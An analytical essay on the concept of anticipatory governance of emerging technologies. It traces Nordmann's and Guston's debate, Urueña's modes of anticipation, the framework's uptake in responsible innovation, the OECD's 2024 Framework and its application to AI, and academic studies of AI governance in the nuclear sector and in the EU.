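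A world transformed by new technology is a future in the other sense. Mind-reading machines, for example, would depend on breakthroughs nobody has made, and their effects would depend on social changes nobody can know about. The inhabitants of that world would be different people, because they would have fitted the machines into their lives and values. Nordmann thinks anticipating such a world is incoherent. He argues that the phrase "emerging technologies" hides this difficulty because it suggests that the new world is already coming in like a tide.

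From this he argues that it is paternalistic to judge future technologies now in order to protect values dear to us. In doing so, we presume to decide for future people, who will judge those technologies while living with them.

Nordmann also sees a practical problem, which is that trying too hard to imagine plausible futures can stop people from noticing what is going on around them. His example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. The idea was not new, yet policy makers and technology assessors did not see it coming. He blames their fixed belief that the latest science would determine the energy supply of the future.

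Nordmann still wants people to imagine other ways of living. Writers of utopias described other societies as places to visit, and readers could weigh them up as tourists do, perhaps taking some ideas home. Nordmann would treat technological scenarios in the same way. People would ask whether an imagined arrangement would be good for people like themselves, without having to decide whether it is plausible. Since they would not be judging for anyone in the future, the charge of paternalism would no longer apply. He argues that once somebody labels the same scenario a "possible future", it gains an advantage over the alternatives and people start preparing for it. He would also rely more on historians, who could, for instance, use the record of "rational drug design" to test the promises of targeted drug delivery.

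In his best-known reply, from the 2013 chapter, which Nordmann quotes, Guston warned that an "ethical ostrich", who refuses to look ahead and attends only to current problems, could help to prolong today's injustices. This partly answers the 2007 critique that speculation drew attention away from more pressing issues. It doesn't answer the 2014 paper, where Nordmann wants people to picture a better world and feel obliged to work toward it. Nordmann thinks that he and Guston share political values but disagree about freedom. Guston believes people exercise their freedom when they try to anticipate the future, while Nordmann believes they are accepting a subordinate place to technology.

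### Which objections survive

Urueña argues that Nordmann attacks only one kind of anticipation. In the broad sense used in futures studies, anticipation is any use of a picture of the future to guide action in the present. Urueña distinguishes four modes:

| Mode | What people take the scenario to be | Example | Place in anticipatory governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictivist | A forecast of what will or probably will happen | Taking an umbrella after reading the weather forecast | Rejected |
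| Strategic | A target to reach or avoid | A research roadmap | Unclear |
| Exploratory | One of several plausible or desirable alternatives | Scenarios for public deliberation | Accepted |
| Critical-hermeneutic | Evidence of its makers' assumptions and interests | Examining who promotes a vision of nanotechnology, and why | Accepted |

Urueña then tests the modes other than prediction against three of Nordmann's complaints: that anticipation treats an imagined future as settled, distracts people from the present and creates an illusion of control. Strategic work is the most vulnerable to these complaints because planners have to fix a target. Exploratory work does better because comparing several conflicting scenarios reminds participants that no future is fixed, although their attention can still drift from the present. Critical-hermeneutic work largely avoids the problems because its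 real subject is what people believe and want today. Urueña recommends starting with this mode and says that only observing actual exercises can settle how well the others perform.

This defence is partly a matter of wording, since Nordmann already recommends examining visions for what they reveal about the present and simply does not call it anticipation. Urueña also treats Nordmann's criticism as narrower than it is. Nordmann explicitly includes knowledge that is not predictive and offers only a sense of what is plausible, which describes exploratory scenarios rather well. For example, *Researching the future*, an article on human genome editing, presents scenario planning in anticipatory governance as not predictive, but also as a way to produce plausible portraits of "what might happen". Denying that a scenario is a forecast does not answer an objection to claims about what might happen.

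How much this matters depends on the purpose of the exercise. Researchers can ask whether people want implants that send thoughts from one brain to another without knowing whether engineers could build them, so Nordmann's imagined worlds would be enough. But a technical check like the one that ruled out the magnetic tattoos is useful to a laboratory choosing its next project, because it needs to know what can be built.

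Urueña quotes Nordmann's remark about paternalism but does not test it. The objection holds against any panel that claims to know what future people will want, and wider participation does not solve this, because future people cannot take part. But Nordmann's own proposal does not avoid the problem either. If a society judges a technology as an imagined arrangement for people like its current members and rejects it, their descendants still live with the decision.

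Fracking is a weak example of the charge that anticipation distracts from the present, because Nordmann offers no evidence that scenario work led people to overlook it. The citizens' forum is a better example, because its moderators turned away questions about nanomaterials already in use. CNS-ASU had also given up a separate programme of historical case studies, the kind of work Nordmann values most. Both were choices about how to run the exercises, and a centre could reverse them without abandoning foresight.

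The disagreement about control is harder to resolve. Nordmann accepts that responsible governance includes managing the consequences of a technology "as they become discernible". Guston wants to begin earlier because, as Collingridge's dilemma holds, changing a technology may already be too expensive by the time people can discern its consequences. Nordmann considers this a limit of the human condition and thinks the proper response is to stay alert and correct mistakes as they appear. To show that more is possible, Guston would need a case in which people redirected a technology before they could know its effects and the new direction proved better.

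## Citations and uptake, 2014 to 2026

In September 2025, Arizona State University's page for *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* showed 426 citations in Scopus, a database of mainly academic publications. That is about 37 a year since the article appeared in print. The total is evidence that scholars keep returning to the article, but it doesn't distinguish between those who used its methods, borrowed a definition or disagreed with it. It also leaves out most government reports and authors who took the idea from somewhere else. Some cite the 2008 handbook chapter, and others cite Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, who used the same term in 2009 for building foresight into government.

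Authors have used the article in three main ways. Some adopt the framework and try to develop foresight, engagement and integration for another technology. Some quote the definition and then follow their own method. Others, more critical, study anticipation as a form of power over the future. People close to Guston, many of whom had worked at CNS-ASU, have adopted the framework most fully.

### From the Arizona centre to responsible innovation

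The centre's last main federal award, worth $6.5 million, ended in August 2015, and the centre closed in 2016. That May, 110 people attended its final event, "Advancing the Legacy of Anticipatory Governance", in Tempe. An attendee from NISE Net, a network of science and children's museums, later wrote that museums help spread the capacity for anticipatory governance through society by engaging the public with emerging technologies.

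By then the university had opened a School for the Future of Innovation in Society, with Guston as founding director until 2021. Erik Fisher and Cynthia Selin, who had led the centre's laboratory and scenario work, became tenured professors there. This eased one of the obstacles Guston had named in 2010, because tenured posts do not end when a grant does. But a school does not replace a centre that could run all three activities on one technology for a decade.

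Guston also found a client in NASA, a federal agency with a decision to make. His curriculum vitae lists a $196,000 NASA award for a participatory assessment of the agency's asteroid programme in 2014 and 2015. The National Citizens' Technology Forum had lacked such a client.

Two later projects took the framework into new fields. Foley, Guston and Sarewitz wrote a 2019 book chapter on geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the environment to counteract climate change. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, cite it for the view that anticipatory governance suits technologies with "high stakes and high uncertainty". They also point out that public assessments of solar geoengineering, carbon sequestration and self-driving cars were one-off exercises that supplied the engagement component without creating a whole system of governance.

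The other project concerned human genome editing. The US National Institutes of Health gave $1.6 million for research from 2019 to 2023 on preparing for the technology with "an anticipatory approach". About $504,000 went to Selin's team at Arizona State, which included Guston. The 2024 article *Governing with Public Engagement*, by Barlevy and 14 colleagues, including Guston, applies the approach to genome editing.

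Anticipatory governance has spread furthest through responsible innovation. In their 2017 handbook chapter *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston define this movement as looking after the future by taking shared responsibility for research and innovation today. They describe a 2013 framework by Stilgoe and colleagues as building on anticipatory governance. The framework's four dimensions are anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. Its designers wanted to go beyond experiments with volunteer academic scientists and connect the findings with the institutions that fund and direct research.

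Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version of responsible innovation called AREA, for anticipation, reflection, engagement and action. Research funders in Norway and the Netherlands set up programmes on responsible innovation, and the European Commission made it a theme of Horizon 2020, its main research funding programme at the time. Guston was the first editor of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, founded in 2014.

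This is good evidence that anticipatory governance has been influential, but weaker evidence that the 2014 article has, because the framework by Stilgoe and colleagues came out a year earlier. The account also comes from two people who helped build the movement. They are candid about its mixed motives, including European officials' wish to avoid another costly surprise like the public's rejection of genetically modified crops or the failure of Dutch smart energy meters over privacy concerns.

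### The OECD Framework

The term reached ministers in April 2024, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, presented a framework at a meeting in Paris. According to the news outlet Science Business, sudden advances in AI had alarmed the science ministers who endorsed it. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) has five elements, which only partly match Guston's three capacities:

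| OECD element | Recommended actions | Nearest part of Guston's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Start from values that liberal democracies share and embed them from agenda-setting to regulation | No separate capacity; values emerge through engagement and integration |
| Strategic intelligence | Scan for early signs of new technologies; use foresight and technology assessment | Foresight |
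| Stakeholder engagement | Consult citizens, companies and civil society, and design strategies with them | Engagement |
| Agile regulation | Review rules repeatedly, test products under supervision, use standards and codes of conduct | No separate capacity, though standards and codes are among the instruments he lists |
| International cooperation | Share evidence and develop common principles and standards | No separate capacity, though he lists treaties |

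The Framework has no separate element for integration. The closest is one of the five actions under stakeholder engagement, which is to "encourage interdisciplinary research and engineering" so that ethical, legal and social considerations enter the development of technology. The element on values also calls for embedding them in the design of research. Neither requires anything like CNS-ASU's laboratory studies. A ministry could follow the Framework without sending anyone into a laboratory, by funding interdisciplinary research teams or publishing a design standard.

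The parts that do match differ in emphasis. The OECD wants strategic intelligence to inform visions, plans and roadmaps, which treat a future as a target. In Urueña's terms this is strategic anticipation, whose place in Guston's scheme is unclear. The OECD also addresses its advice mainly to governments and asks for cooperation across their agencies, whereas Guston places the capacity in society at large. However, the OECD's additions fill a gap, because Guston's three capacities can show people what might need to change, but a regulator still needs rules it can revise, and most technologies cross borders.

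The resemblance does not show that the OECD took its Framework from Guston. Its Framework brochure credits existing OECD standards, tools and good practices, and cites no academic work. The best evidence of a connection is an earlier OECD chapter, *Emerging technology governance* (2023), which cites Guston's article once, as an example of how people in science policy had been "laying the groundwork" for anticipatory technology governance. The chapter proposes a framework of values, design criteria and tools. Its criteria are anticipation, inclusivity and alignment, adaptivity, and international cooperation. These resemble four of the later Framework's five elements, and the chapter's emphasis on shared values corresponds to the fifth.

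The same OECD official presented both stages of the work in 2023. *An Anticipatory Framework for the Governance of Emerging Technology* (Winickoff, 2023), a talk given in March, opened with five reasons for governing technology, from social disruption to public distrust. *Realising the Transformative Potential of Technology* (Winickoff, 2023), which introduced the draft Framework in September, gave the same five. Guston had addressed an OECD working party on responsible innovation in December 2015, so OECD staff knew his work before they wrote the Framework. However, a single citation in a long chapter cannot establish how much they took from it.

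The OECD has since applied the Framework. Its *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes both a neurotechnology toolkit organised around the five elements and TArGET Health, a tool developed with the World Health Organization for assessing new health technologies. Its May 2026 policy paper, *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology*, uses the elements to compare national policies.

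### The OECD's report on AI

In February 2025 the OECD published *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which applies the Framework to AI. *Steering AI's Future* sorts existing initiatives, most of them the OECD's own, under the five elements. Under guiding values, it lists the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, and an online catalogue of tools for putting the principles into practice.

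For strategic intelligence, they describe the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find and classify news reports of harm or danger from AI. They acknowledge that its data are most likely incomplete, and possibly unrepresentative, because it relies on the media. An expert group on AI futures, at work since July 2023, reviewed the literature, held discussions and consulted the public. It identified 21 potential benefits of AI, 38 potential risks and 66 possible policy responses, then chose priorities among them.

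The report defines foresight much as Guston does, as a way to widen the range of plausible futures rather than "get the future right". Yet its list of methods includes surveys in which experts forecast when AI will reach certain milestones, and the extrapolation of current data to predict what comes next. Guston distinguishes anticipation from this kind of work, but the report includes both without discussing the difference.

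Perset and colleagues divide engagement into three levels, from lowest to highest. The OECD informs people through blogs and social media, consults them on specific projects, and works with them, mainly through official working parties and a network of more than 400 experts. They advise governments to consult citizens only when citizens can influence the decision, but most of the collaboration they describe is among officials and specialists.

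The report's discussion of agile regulation covers technical standards, guidelines for responsible business conduct and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. On international cooperation, it points to efforts to make national rules compatible and share good practice. It comes closest to integration in advising developers to build values into every phase of an AI system's development using the catalogue of tools, but developers can use such a tool without anyone from outside asking why they are building the system.

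The report is a useful overview of what the OECD was doing. It does not test the Framework, because several of the initiatives began before the Framework existed, and the report does not try to show that the five elements changed how anyone governed AI.

### Two academic studies of AI

Guston's curriculum vitae lists some work close to AI. He has helped to supervise three postdoctoral researchers in a programme on AI and society, and in 2022 and 2023 he led a $100,000 Meta-funded project on responsible innovation at the company. But other researchers wrote the academic papers that apply his definition to AI, and they combine it with methods from other sources.

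Verma and Williams proposed their observatory in April 2025 because AI was spreading through nuclear research and engineering faster than anyone was documenting it. Engineers were using or studying it to design reactor cores, plan maintenance and run reactors with few or no human operators. Verma and Williams base their case for acting early on the Fukushima accident. Planners chose the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency diesel generators before construction began, and both decisions made the accident worse.

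The observatory was only a plan, so the paper has no results. It would begin with an annual international survey of researchers, practitioners, regulators and students, followed by interviews. The results would go on a public website. Workshops would bring AI and nuclear specialists together with members of the public, with the eventual aim of agreeing on norms for using AI. A confidential review board might summarise uses that companies would not disclose. Verma and Williams also want to try anticipatory governance on a small scale at several nuclear sites before anyone uses it more widely.

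They cite Guston for the definition, but draw on Fuerth as well and arrive at five components:

- Hindsight is knowledge of the technology's history and of how people governed similar ones.
- Insight is knowledge of the intentions and biases of those who seek to govern.
- Topsight is an understanding of how the technology interacts with other systems, such as the power grid.
- Prescience is attention to faint signs of what may be coming.
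- Engagement covers the hopes and fears of different publics as well as those of experts.

Engagement is the same as Guston's capacity of that name, and prescience is a form of foresight. Integration is not on the list, although trials at nuclear sites could come close to it if the visitors worked with engineers on their decisions. Hindsight brings back the historical case studies that CNS-ASU had dropped.

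The other study, *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), asked experts about the future of AI regulation in Europe. It used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey that maps disagreements among experts instead of pressing them toward a consensus. Of the 203 AI policy specialists invited in 2024, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Most came from universities, think tanks and European Union institutions.

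The main finding was a gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected. For example, 86% considered strong global institutions for AI governance desirable by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. They also favoured new ways for citizens to take part but doubted these would come about. When they had to rank their priorities, citizen participation came last. One respondent explained that it was even more important to define the governance mechanisms that participation could feed into.

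When asked what would keep the EU's AI Act effective as technology changes, 84% of respondents rated sufficient resources for enforcement as important. Regulatory sandboxes, which the OECD recommends, came last of six options, at 50%. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, which the authors think may have increased the support for formal regulation. They consider the finding on enforcement less affected, since companies also want legal certainty. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026, reports that the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

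The study uses only foresight from Guston's three capacities. The questionnaire covers citizen participation, but the method doesn't include it, and nobody worked with AI developers. The foresight also differs from Guston's, because the experts rated how probable each development was, while CNS-ASU had chosen plausibility to avoid such ratings. Ojanen and colleagues cite page 219 of the article for their definition of anticipatory governance, but they call it an "institutional capacity", while Guston described a capacity "extended through society". Their definition suits a study of regulators but leaves out the museums, laboratories and citizens he had in mind.

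### Anticipation as power

Critical studies use "anticipatory governance" to describe something governments and experts already do, often with computer models. Aykut, Demortain and Benbouzid cite Guston's article in this sense in *The Politics of Anticipatory Expertise* (2019). They argue that forecasts and scenarios turn the future into something officials can study and act on, but also reduce its openness. They ask who gets to describe the future and what happens to the alternatives, whereas Nordmann had asked whether anyone can know the future well enough to prepare for it.

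Most of their examples involve models. They cite a study by Brian Wynne of a global energy forecast, which found that the model's assumptions limited "what policies are even conceivable". Flood modellers similarly decide what society needs to know about flooding, usually without academic review. One article in the special issue they introduce examines PredPol, commercial software that forecasts where crimes will occur and draws on methods for predicting earthquake aftershocks. The software helps police use their time efficiently, but its forecasts do not account for the social causes of crime.

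Most of these cases involve the prediction that Guston rejects, so they are not direct evidence against his scheme. The argument still applies to his scheme, because somebody also has to choose the scenarios for a public discussion, as the organisers of the citizens' forum did. The OECD's work on AI raises the same issue, because its AI Incidents Monitor omits harms that journalists do not report, however many people suffer them.

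Aykut and colleagues want researchers to study how rival groups use forecasts and scenarios in political struggles, but they do not conclude that people should stop describing the future. In Aykut's own history of French and German energy policy, models first helped establish a particular view of the energy system and the choices available. In the 1970s, activists used new modelling techniques to propose different futures, which gave them new ways to intervene in policy. This supports Guston's hope that excluded people can offer visions of their own, although the activists succeeded by learning to model rather than by joining a panel that someone else had convened.
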